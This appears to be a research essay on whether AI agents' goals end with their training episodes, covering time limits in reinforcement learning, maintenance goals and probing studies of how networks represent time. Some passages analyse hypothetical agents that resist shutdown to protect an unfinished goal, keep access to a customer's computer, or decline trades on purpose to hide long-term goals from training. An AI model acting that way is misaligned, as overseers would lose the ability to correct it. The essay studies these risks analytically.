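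How developers handle a time limit can depend on one line of code. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a standard software library, warns against code that multiplies the next state's value by zero whenever an episode ends. The code should do this only when the episode terminated, and should keep the value when a time limit cut the episode short. Since version 0.26, the library has reported the two events separately. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) observes that many environments have step limits but don't show the agent how many steps remain, and it treats the handling of what it calls abandoned episodes as a setting to vary. For off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice. The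 third agent in the table is trained this way, without a clock.

Parts of training other than the update rule may also matter. In the game by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop of selection did. The researchers could largely undo its effect by moving the learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the benefit of each act of cooperation.

### What carries over to language models

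Unlike the Hopper, a language model usually gets its reward at the end of the episode. That reward is the only one in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) and often the dominant one in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

The choice between the two returns then matters much less. A Hopper that keeps going keeps earning reward, so a time limit takes away reward it could have had. But a coding agent can earn nothing more once the grader has scored its program, so the unlimited and time-limited sums of reward are equal. Neither return gives the agent a reason to care, or not to care, whether the program still works next year. Pardo and colleagues' experiments concern time limits that interrupt an agent mid-task, whereas many coding sessions end when the agent decides it has finished.

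Until the program is scored, the time left matters as much as it does for the Hopper. A half-repaired program is promising with forty turns left and nearly worthless with one. Unlike the gridworld agent, a language model can see the transcript of its work so far, so in principle it can count its turns, but it may not make use of a deadline. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out requests by writing code. In every turn the model could read its total budget, set in turns, tokens or calls to other software, and how much of it was left.

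When the reward depended only on completing the task, the larger model used about the same number of turns or software calls whatever its budget was. It could see the budget, but exceeding it carried no penalty, since these training runs continued past that point. When exceeding the budget reduced the reward, the model adapted by making about 1.9 software calls per turn when given ten turns, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when given 32. The model trained on success alone made about one call per turn regardless of the budget. The model trained with the penalty also adjusted to turn budgets it had not seen in training. It adjusted less when the budget counted software calls, because the number of calls then depended more on the task's difficulty than on the budget.

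Pardo and colleagues showed that an agent can't learn a deadline it can't detect. This result shows that an agent may also ignore a deadline it can see if nothing depends on it. Lamb and colleagues also tried stopping each training run at the budget, much as the clock stops the Hopper. On average across all their experiments, this did 7.6 percentage points worse than the best method. Letting the run continue but giving it no reward did only 3.3 points worse, perhaps because the model could then learn from exceeding the budget.

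These budgets limit the model's work without necessarily limiting what it cares about. An agent that hurries to deliver a program within ten turns has learned when to stop working, but it may still care what happens to the program afterwards, and we can't tell from the budgets in the experiment whether it does. The Hopper's deadline limited both its work and what it cared about, because its reward came from the hopping itself.

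Partial-episode bootstrapping works less well for language models because it needs a value function, and a popular family of training methods for these models has none. One of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), only compares the scores of whole attempts, as *Drowning in Routine* (2026) explains. When a length limit cuts an answer short, there is no estimate of what would have followed. Developers can instead change how training treats unfinished answers. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system that penalises them by default. Leaving them out of the update raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 36%, because the default had penalised sound reasoning merely for being long. A later version subtracts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then a steadily growing amount that reaches a full point at 20,480.

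These choices affect how a model treats the limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that with a limit of about 20,000 tokens, models that had learned only from finished answers tended to write longer ones. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that penalising unfinished answers in its last stage of mathematics training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, made the model more concise and more accurate. Yet the penalised model improved by about one point when it had 64,000 tokens. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), an agent that writes database queries performed best when it trained with a limit of ten turns and was then allowed fifteen in use. Neither system treated its training limit as the point where effort stops being worthwhile, although putting extra time into an unfinished task falls short of caring about the task once it is over.

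Some training methods for language models do add an estimate at a cut-off. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, updates a model after every 8,000 tokens of an answer that may run to 24,000. At the cut, the algorithm assumes that the next token would leave the expected reward unchanged, and it uses the current estimate in place of the rest of the answer. The answer then continues in the next round. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trains coding agents on shortened sessions, using a prediction of the final score. Its agents solved 57.8% of the validation problems, 3.5 percentage points more than agents trained on full sessions, and used about half as many tokens in training.

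Both methods count value beyond a cut-off, as the Hopper's training did, but only up to the final score. The value of an unfinished proof is the chance that the finished proof will be correct, and nothing that happens after grading affects it. Developers could extend the technique by training a predictor of whether a program will still work in a year and adding its forecast to the reward at delivery. This would reward the agent for consequences long after the episode. The two-step coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how much such choices affect what a language model learns. The two training methods used the same tasks and the same reward for each step, and the model came across the trick of writing easy tests under both, so the difference in what it learned came from how far back the reward was credited.

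## Reaching a state and keeping it

Rewarding a coding agent based on a forecast of its program's performance next year would give it a reason to keep the program working. Ordinary training only rewards it for getting the tests to pass, and an agent that wants the tests to pass may or may not also want them to keep passing. Researchers who design planning agents distinguish achievement goals, which aim to bring about a state that doesn't yet hold, from maintenance goals, which aim to preserve a state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured, which combines the two. The runner completes the marathon at the finish line but has to avoid injury throughout.

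Whether an agent wants to reach a state or keep it affects when the agent can stop. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) treats an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it has achieved the goal, knows it to be impossible, or finds it no longer relevant, perhaps because the person who asked for it has changed their mind. An agent that only wanted to see the tests pass can stop when they do. Success so far doesn't complete the goal of keeping them passing, so an agent with that goal needs some other reason to stop, such as an end date in the goal itself.

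An agent can maintain a state by repairing the program after the tests fail or by taking precautions before anything goes wrong. Precautions are more useful for telling goals apart, since the agent puts effort into them while the tests are still passing.

### The options in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements whose truth can change from one step to the next. In classical planning, as Abel and Ho note, a goal is typically just a condition on states of affairs. Temporal logic adds operators for when the condition has to hold. Let p stand for "all the tests pass", F for "at some step from now on", and G for "at every step from now on". The main options are then:

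- F p, "eventually p": the tests pass at least once.
- G p, "always p": the tests pass at every step, starting now.
- F G p, "eventually always p": from some step onward, the tests pass and never fail again.
- p at T: the tests pass at step T, whatever happens before or after. The notation for this is Xᵀ p, where X means "at the next step" and the agent counts T steps from now.

Suppose the tests fail at first and start passing at step 10. The table compares three ways things might go from there.

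| Goal | Tests pass from step 10 on | Tests break for good at step 15 | Tests break for good at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | Met | Met | Met |
| p at step 20 | Met | Not met | Met |
| F G p | Met | Not met | Not met |
| G p | Not met | Not met | Not met |

G p fails in every column because the tests were failing at the start. G p suits an agent that takes over a working program, but an agent that has to fix a broken program and then keep it working needs a goal like F G p.

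The meaning of these formulas also depends on where the steps stop. If there are only 20 steps, F G p is equivalent to p at step 20. Tests that pass from some step to the end must pass at step 20, and tests that pass at step 20 have passed from that step to the end, even if they only started passing then. If the world continues past step 20, the two goals are no longer equivalent, because tests that pass at step 20 can later fail for good. A grader who looks at the program only at step 20 therefore gives the same score to an agent that wants the tests to pass at step 20 and to one that wants them to pass for good, as long as both leave them passing. However long the grader waits before looking, a working program might still fail later and a failing one might still be repaired for good, which is also one reason such goals can be hard to learn.

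### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose the coding agent gets the tests to pass at step 10 of a 20-step episode. Without a safeguard, the program has a 0.20 chance of breaking before step 20, perhaps because another process updates a library it depends on. The agent can add a safeguard, such as locking the library to its current version, which cuts that chance to 0.05. Success scores 1, and adding the safeguard subtracts 0.05. To see what the agent would gain if it also cared about later steps, assume that the same risks apply again in the ten steps after the episode, and that nobody repairs the program if it breaks.

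| What the agent values | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests having passed at some point | 1 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | −0.05 |
| The tests passing at step 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The tests passing at step 30 | 0.80² = 0.64 | 0.95² − 0.05 ≈ 0.85 | about 0.21 |

An agent that only wants the tests to have passed gains nothing from the safeguard, so adding it is a net loss. The other two agents both benefit from adding it. If the grader checks the program at step 20, training will reward adding the safeguard, but this doesn't show whether the agent cares about step 30. Maintaining a state until the end of an episode is still a within-episode goal, so evidence that an agent maintains states isn't by itself evidence that it cares about what happens after the episode.

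These two agents would choose differently if using the safeguard meant a larger deduction from their payoff, such as 0.20. An agent that cares about step 20 would get 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 with the safeguard and 0.80 without it, so it would decline. An agent that cares about step 30 would get about 0.70 with it and 0.64 without it, so it would use it. A grader who looks only at step 20 would then give the second agent a lower average score, and training would make it less likely to use the safeguard. Carlsmith warns that trades of this kind are weaker evidence of a model's goals once the model understands how its training works, because a model that wants to protect a long-term goal might decline them on purpose.

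The safeguard's value is harder to determine for an agent that values the working program indefinitely. If the risk of breakage is the same in every further ten steps, a program that nobody repairs will eventually fail with or without the safeguard. The chance of meeting F G p is zero in both cases, so an agent that cared only about that formula would have no reason to add the safeguard. If the agent instead counts the checks the program passes at steps 20, 30, 40 and so on, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 without the safeguard and 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 with it, so the agent would give up a great deal to have it. "The tests should go on passing" could mean either goal, so the phrase alone doesn't determine how much care an agent would take.

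### When success ends the episode

The example assumes that the episode continues for ten steps after the tests first pass. Suppose developers instead end it as soon as the tests pass. The goals F p (the tests pass at some point), p at the last step, and F G p (the tests pass from some step through to the end) are then met in exactly the same episodes, because every successful episode stops at its first success. No episode includes a program that worked and then broke, or a working program that the agent could protect. Training never visits the states in which the goals differ, so what the agent would do there depends on how it generalises.

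This kind of training can still penalise one sort of maintenance. If the agent can add the safeguard at step 8, before the tests pass, doing so lowers its reward by 0.05, and the episode ends before the safeguard has any benefit. Over many episodes the agent will learn to leave out such precautions before the tests pass, but it won't learn what to do once the program works. It might leave them out because it is indifferent to durability or because it believes that precautions don't help.

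Developers also have a technical reason to end episodes on success. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the agent's most recent experience, and Abel and Ho report a theorem that rewards of this kind cannot express some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable. The goal "the tests have passed at some point" raises this sort of difficulty. If the tests are failing at step 20, the program might be in the same state whether they passed at step 10 or never passed. A reward for each step on which they pass would measure how long they passed rather than whether they ever did. To reward a single success, developers can give the reward function some memory of past events, or they can stop the episode when the success occurs. Stopping is simpler, but the episode then leaves out everything that happens after the success.

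Standard test problems in reinforcement learning differ in whether they reward an agent for staying in a state or only for reaching it. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The agent loses a point on every step until the car reaches the flag at the top, which ends the episode. It has an incentive to arrive quickly but none to slow down, because nothing after the flag affects its score. The Fetch tasks, which use a simulated robot arm, usually run for 50 steps whether or not the arm has succeeded, and the agent loses a point on each step that the object is away from its target. In one of them, the arm has to hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach. If the episode ended on success, a puck that crossed the target at full speed would score as well as one that stopped there. Because the agent keeps losing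 points while the puck is off the target, it has to learn to hit the puck softly enough that it stays there.

Developers can get odd results if they mix the two designs. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 for every step it spends next to the target, and 1 for touching it, which ends the episode. With twenty steps left, waiting beside the target earns 18 points and touching it earns 1. The agent learns to wait, although the developers wanted it to touch the target.

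The Fetch design teaches an agent to keep things where they belong, but only for 50 steps. Whether the objective continues past that cut-off depends on the kind of correction that Pardo and colleagues studied. Many coding sessions have a third structure, in which the agent decides when to hand over its work and the grader then runs the tests once. An agent that gets the tests to pass at step 10 but breaks them at step 15 while tidying up loses the reward, so it learns to protect a working program until it hands it over. The final step T depends partly on the agent, which stops when it judges the task done.

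### Solving the problem and having it solved

If a state can't be undone, an agent that reaches it doesn't have to do anything to keep it. For example, a maths problem stays solved once somebody has solved it correctly. In Carlsmith's maths example, the goal can therefore outlast the episode only if the agent runs out of time before solving the problem. The goal of having a working program can also outlast an episode in which the agent succeeds, because the program may break afterwards.

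In a footnote to the maths example, Carlsmith distinguishes a model that cares that "I" solve the problem from one that cares only that the problem be solved. He doesn't discuss the consequences, but the distinction matters for both kinds of goal. With the odds given earlier, a model that only wants the problem solved would rather write a letter urging others to solve it than work on it. The letter wouldn't satisfy a model that wants to solve the problem personally, so that model would work on it, which is also what earns reward.

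How far into the future such a personal goal extends depends on what the model counts as itself. If "I" means the process running in this session, the chance to solve the problem disappears when the session ends, so the goal is in effect a within-episode goal even though it includes no deadline. If "I" includes later sessions, or later versions of the same model, then a model that fails today has a reason to seek another attempt. It would also have more reason to make sure it still exists to make that attempt than a model whose goal is for anyone to solve the problem. A personal goal could therefore be safer or more worrying than an impersonal one.

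Once an agent has achieved something, later events can't undo the achievement. If the coding agent wants to have written a program that passed its tests, a breakage next month doesn't change the fact that it wrote one. But the breakage does matter if the agent wants the program to work. "Getting the tests to pass" could describe either goal.

### The paperclip count and the cauldron

Some well-known arguments in AI safety conclude that an agent would keep working long after it had apparently finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it has a million, since it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. It counts them again, inspects each one, and builds more and more computing hardware to reduce the remaining doubt. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading group notes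 on Bostrom's book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in *Fantasia*. The broom chooses actions that maximise its expected score, so it can have reason to keep working even though its goal looks modest, with a full cauldron earning the whole score and extra water adding nothing. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability further. Soares suggests that it might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" requires the water to be slightly above the brim.

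The leak and the worry about the brim are different problems. A leak matters only if the broom wants the cauldron to stay full, so it concerns persistence. The worry about the brim concerns whether the broom has succeeded at all, and it would arise even if the broom wanted the cauldron to be full just once. Bostrom's recounting is an example of the second problem. An AI that only wanted to have made a million paperclips, and didn't care if they later rusted, would still have a reason to recount them.

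However, doubt gives the AI a reason to recount only because it can make up any shortfall, and a paperclip made late still counts. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the AI is short, and each recount has a 90% chance of revealing a shortfall, which the AI then corrects. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and all future recounts together can never add more than 0.001. If recounting uses up nothing the AI values, it never stops. If each recount loses it just 0.0001, on a scale where success is worth 1, it stops after one. The argument therefore depends on the agent having spare resources and no other use for them. That is a reasonable assumption for an AI with a single goal and vast power, but a poor one for a coding agent that loses reward for every extra step.

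Bostrom doubts that some ways of making the goal less demanding would work. An AI that would accept anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips still can't be certain that it has hit that range. A reader's comment below *Superintelligence 12* suggests letting the AI stop when it is 89 to 95% certain. Bostrom objects to such thresholds because an extravagant plan would meet them as well as a sensible one would, and they give the AI no reason to choose the sensible one.

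A deadline does more to stop the recounting. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at noon on Friday, then on Friday afternoon the AI may still be unsure whether it succeeded, but no recount can change the result. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* (2014), asked Bostrom about limiting an AI to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that once the AI had made all 1,000, it might count them again or build a more accurate counting device, perhaps one as big as a planet. That makes sense while some of the ten days remain, but if the ten days are part of the goal, the device is no use to the AI once they are over.

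Bostrom could reply that a deadline may not stop the AI, because an AI that doubts its memory can also doubt its clock. If it gives even a tiny probability to the tenth day not being over, a recount might still help. The AI would have much less reason to act than before, and less as time goes on, but an agent with unlimited free resources might need only a very small reason.

A deadline also doesn't moderate behavior before it arrives. A broom that wants the cauldron full at noon could take extreme measures all morning, including resisting anyone who tried to switch it off. Soares lists separate lines of research for this problem, such as finding ways to make an AI try less hard or avoid large side effects. After noon, the broom would have no reason of its own to resist being switched off, but a broom that wanted the cauldron to stay full would have a reason to resist as long as a leak was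 possible.

### Work that is handed over

One objection is that this argument misunderstands what a task is. When someone hires a plumber to fix a tap, both understand that the job is finished when the tap works and the customer has accepted it. The plumber doesn't keep coming back to check it. Soares says that Mickey presumably had a limited, "task-like" goal of this kind in mind. Language models learn what "fix this bug" means from a lot of human writing in which people finish jobs and move on, so perhaps they also learn that the job ends when they hand it over. In temporal logic, the goal would be p at T, where T is the time of handover.

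Cohen and Levesque's conditions allow for such an ending without a clock. If an agent works on a program because a user wants it done, the goal stops being relevant when the user accepts the result. A model that had learned the ordinary idea of a task would then have learned a time limit as part of it. It would already have the extra structure that Carlsmith, in his default argument, says a time limit requires.

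Soares points out that an AI can know a great deal about human concepts without that knowledge changing its objective. He is responding to a related suggestion, that a sufficiently intelligent AI will understand vague instructions the way people intend them. By the same reasoning, a model could know that a plumber's job ends at handover and still care whether the program works next year. The point has less force for systems that start out as language models, if Wheaton is right that feedback attaches their goals to concepts they already have. It would still be unclear whether feedback attaches the goal to the whole concept of a task, including its ending, or only to the part about producing a working program. Both goals would earn the same reward in sessions that end at handover.

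A handover also limits a worker's duties more clearly than it limits what the worker cares about. A good plumber hopes the tap won't leak later, and would choose the better washer if both cost the same. Customers want that attitude because durability is part of what they are paying for. The coding agent might likewise add the safeguard because a well-made program has one. "Well made" describes the program at handover, even though it concerns how the program will behave later. Up to the handover, an agent that cared only about delivering a well-made program would behave just like one that cared about how the program ran next year. But if they had the chance to keep access to the customer's computer to repair the program later, only the second agent might have a reason to take it.

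Some jobs are never finished and handed over. A company might ask an agent to keep a website running, answer customers as they write in, or make sure the tests still pass after every change its programmers make. These are maintenance goals from the start, and the agent is supposed to continue until somebody tells it to stop. Developers may still train it for such work in hour-long episodes, with a score at the end of each. But the request has no time limit, and an agent that has understood it correctly will expect the website to matter in the next hour too.

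## What neural networks represent about time

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent that runs the website has adopted a goal with no end date, because an agent with a one-hour goal would do the same work during that hour. Researchers can also look inside the network, which could encode how much of the current answer is left, such as 300 tokens (words or parts of words), or how far away an outcome is, such as a customer's visit to the site next month. It could also encode a time index for the goal, so that the site has to work at step 20 and nothing after step 20 counts. Only the time index would put an end date on the goal. There is good evidence that networks encode the first two, but researchers have hardly looked for a time index.

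### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for the token, known as its hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some fact from these numbers:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, ŷ is the prediction, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers collect examples with known answers, choose the w and b that best predict those answers, and test the formula on new examples. They don't change the network. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself from partial information, and they would learn little about the network from its success.

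If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the hidden state, but the network may not use it. Suppose the hidden state contains the length of the user's question, and long questions usually get long answers. A probe could then predict the answer's length fairly well even if the network didn't use that information to decide when to stop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the hidden states of reasoning models contain signals about whether an answer is correct, but that the models don't reliably use these signals to stop checking, so they continue unproductively.

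To find out whether information affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene. In activation steering, they add a multiple of some direction d to the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + α·d/‖d‖

Researchers can test a direction d by adding αd to the network's hidden state, where the number α sets the strength of the push and a negative α reverses it. If a probe uses d to predict answer length, and pushing along d makes answers longer, then d can influence length. But a strong push may take the hidden state to values it never has in normal use, and a push in an unrelated direction might also make answers longer. Careful experiments therefore compare the result with an equally strong push in a random direction. Another method, activation patching, copies part of the hidden state from one run into another, so the inserted values are ones the network produced itself.

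### How much of the answer is left

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden states reveal how many tokens it has left to write. The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts. Five sets contained maths problems, exam questions or trivia, and the other two asked the model to count up or down.

One probe predicted the length of the whole answer using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On the five natural-language sets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the error of a baseline that always guessed the median length. With Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, for example, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average and the baseline by 59. No probe could predict length perfectly, because a model chooses its words partly at random. When the researchers drew ten answers to each of these maths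 problems, the lengths differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. A formula that used only the length and wording of the question achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline, so the probe was probably relying in part on simple information about the prompt.

Another probe estimated the remaining length at every token of the answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and prompt set, it was more accurate than counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. The hidden states therefore gain information about length as the answer develops. The biggest revisions came at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider something they have just written. At the 55 cases Merzouk and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B's answers, the probe's estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable points elsewhere it fell by 0.7. This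 could mean that the model represents that more work remains, but the comparison did not rule out that the probe had learned to associate "Wait" with long answers.

Steering along the probe's direction changed how much the model wrote. Llama-3.1-8B normally used 227 tokens on the school maths problems. Steering one way at layer 24 cut this to 155, and steering equally hard the other way raised it to 283. The researchers chose the layer and strength after seeing which worked, and they did not try a random direction. They say they have not shown that the model uses this estimate when it is not being steered.

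Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026) ran a related experiment on progress through a chain of reasoning in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time and missed by about one part on average. On chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which were not in its training data, it was right only 21.2% of the time. That drop suggests, as Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also warn, that the probe relied partly on how many tokens had gone by and how long chains usually are. They also trained models to print a progress estimate while reasoning, and the best one was off by about 16 percentage points on maths problems. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning,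 describes work that found a direction inside models that represents progress and used it to control how long they reason.

These results matter for the default argument, which treats a time limit as extra structure that training would have to supply. A network that tracks how much it has left to write already has some of this structure, and it counts in tokens, the unit Carlsmith expects models to use for time. By contrast, the simulated robots of Pardo and colleagues needed remaining time as a separate input.

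However, the encoded quantity is a forecast of when the model will stop writing on its own, not of when an outside limit will stop it. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that hit their cap of 1,024 tokens, which removed 31 to 37.5% of Llama's answers on one set of long reasoning problems. Their probe learned only from answers that the model finished, so the experiment doesn't test whether hidden states encode an upcoming cut-off. A model can also forecast the end of its answer without giving less weight to what happens afterwards, just as someone finishing a letter may still care a great deal about how the recipient takes it.

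### How far away an outcome is

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) looks for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its temporal preference, meaning how the timing of an outcome affects how much the model values it. Four methods, including probes and activation patching, pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. A linear probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy. In the patching experiments, attention at layer 24, which moves information between tokens, was one of the most important components.

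The researchers then gave the model prompts with 17 time horizons, from seconds to centuries. A time horizon here is the future moment at which someone will judge the outcome. The hidden states formed clusters in order of horizon length, but the direction that separated short from long horizons flipped between parts of the prompt. It became stable at the token that ends the user's turn, where the hidden state showed the length of the horizon but not yet which option the model would choose. Three tokens later, at the start of the model's turn, the choice was clearly visible. Over these few tokens, attention seems to turn a graded representation of time into a preference for one of two options.

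Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether such a model could follow a simple deadline, using 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a horizon of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. Its answers depended mainly on the order in which the options appeared and almost not at all on the size of the larger sum, so it wasn't weighing the two options and finding them equally good.

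Of 29 other models, only some frontier models (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3) chose, in 95 to 100% of cases, the option that could arrive in time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

This is an unusually clear case of a network failing to use information it has. Qwen3-4B's hidden states contained the horizon, and stating one in the prompt changed which components mattered. With a stated horizon, patching the upper layers' feed-forward components, which process each token separately, had strong effects. Without one, patching them did little, and the effect came mostly from attention at layers 21 and 22 (though this comparison used only ten pairs of prompts). So the deadline had some influence on the computation, but not in a way that led to a sensible choice. From the probe's 99.2% alone, one would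 probably have expected the model to do much better.

The frontier models show that a network can apply a deadline that someone attaches to a goal, but this time index belongs to the user's goal. A financial adviser whose client needs money within three years will recommend the investment that pays out in six months, whether or not the adviser cares what happens to the client in year four. A model likewise has to represent distant dates correctly to give useful answers about pensions or mortgages, whatever its own goals are.

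The researchers also gave several models a standard questionnaire that measures how steeply people discount delayed money. Psychologists usually describe the results with the formula

V = r / (1 + k·D)

where r is the amount, D is the delay in days and V is what the delayed amount is worth now. For people k is about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. Qwen3-4B's answers gave a k of 0.0025, which makes the same offer worth $80. Under this formula the value of a delayed reward shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas a within-episode goal requires it to be zero from a certain point on. Again, though, answers to questions about money may reveal little about what the model pursues when it is working on a task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the model's preferences unstable from one context to another.

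### Steering the choice between now and later

Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift Qwen3-4B's preferences by steering the model. Steering at layer 22 gave the best result, making the odds of a long-term over a short-term answer about 3.4 times higher. Steering towards the short term also made the style of the model's open-ended answers more like triage. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where in the network a representation affects behaviour.

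Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran a more thorough steering experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Shenk worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. They used 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, a question about planning a project had one answer about what the team could deliver in the next 30 days and another about the position it wanted in ten years. They recorded the model's hidden states as it processed each answer, then computed the steering direction as the average hidden state for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones. Used as a probe, this direction correctly classified 96% of answers to new questions and 77% of answers to questions that never mentioned time.

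They then asked the model whether a user should take some money now or a larger amount later, with delays ranging from one hour to ten years. The steering direction came from answers in words, so this tested it on a new kind of task. The table shows the results of steering at layer 40, averaged over the delays.

| Steering | Later payment that the model treats as equal to $100 now | Choices for the later payment |
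|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | $834 | 36% |
| None | $267 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | $112 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. For a ten-year wait, the amount the model required was more than 56 times as large when it was steered towards the short term as when it was steered towards the long term. Mráz and Shenk also tried a random direction of the same size, which produced smaller shifts with no consistent pattern. The steering was strong, at more than a third of the size of the hidden state, so the results show what the direction can do but not its role in normal use.

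The direction may represent something other than time. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, while short-term answers tend to be urgent and practical. One of their questions is what the first priority should be when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage, and the long-term answer is to redesign the system so that it can't happen again. A direction that separates these answers could represent calm as opposed to alarm, or strategy as opposed to detail. Moderate steering towards the long term also made the model's travel plans pass common-sense checks more often on a standard benchmark. A direction for careful planning would explain that improvement at least as well as one for valuing later rewards.

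Even if the direction represented only time, the experiment wouldn't settle whether episode-bounded goals are unnatural. It shows that researchers can adjust how much weight a model gives to later rewards when it advises someone. It doesn't show that this weight drops to zero at any point, let alone at the end of an episode.

### Plans without dates

Evidence about a network's own goals has to come from systems that are pursuing something. The best-understood example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in ability to look ahead.

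Their probes recovered a plan from the agent's hidden state. For each square on the board, the probes could predict whether the agent would step onto it again before the episode ended and, if so, from which direction. They could also predict this for boxes being pushed. The agent also used these plans. In one test, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, then edited the hidden state to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as its next move. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits. In a similar test with box routes, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

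Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent's plan specified when each action would happen. They trained probes on the agent's entire hidden state to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes that saw only the board, although they had 64 times as many parameters as the successful probes for single squares. The researchers concluded that the agent does not plan by listing its actions in order. It stores what will happen at each square, but apparently not the step at which it will happen.

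Other work on the same type of network found that it represents the order of moves roughly, as "soon" and "later". *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported that the network's plan predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that some channels (sets of numbers with one value for each square) predict moves up to about ten steps away, while others predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over, and then the move passes to a short-term channel. The researchers informally labelled one further channel as tracking time, but a channel that counts steps would not by itself put a limit on the goal.

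They also found that the network extends a route square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until negative signals at targets and walls stop it. The plan therefore ends at a place. Its length has a practical limit because the network had trained on boards ten squares wide and couldn't keep longer routes stable. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level 40 squares wide. A system can thus plan only a limited distance ahead without representing any date at which its goal expires.

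None of these Sokoban studies found a time index on the goal, and an agent has little reason to learn one in this game. In Bush and colleagues' version, a level ends when every box is on a target or when the agent reaches a random limit of 115 to 120 steps. The agent's view of the board includes no clock. Their recordings average about 36 steps per episode, so the limit rarely mattered. And because success ends the level, an agent that wants the boxes on the targets for now earns the same reward in training as one that wants them there for good.

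In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. They asked the model to move through a grid to a goal square in as few steps as possible. From its hidden states, they could recover roughly where the goal was, how far away it was to within about three steps, and some of the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about a move, their decoder predicted its next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The decoder predicted all of the first five actions correctly in at most about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

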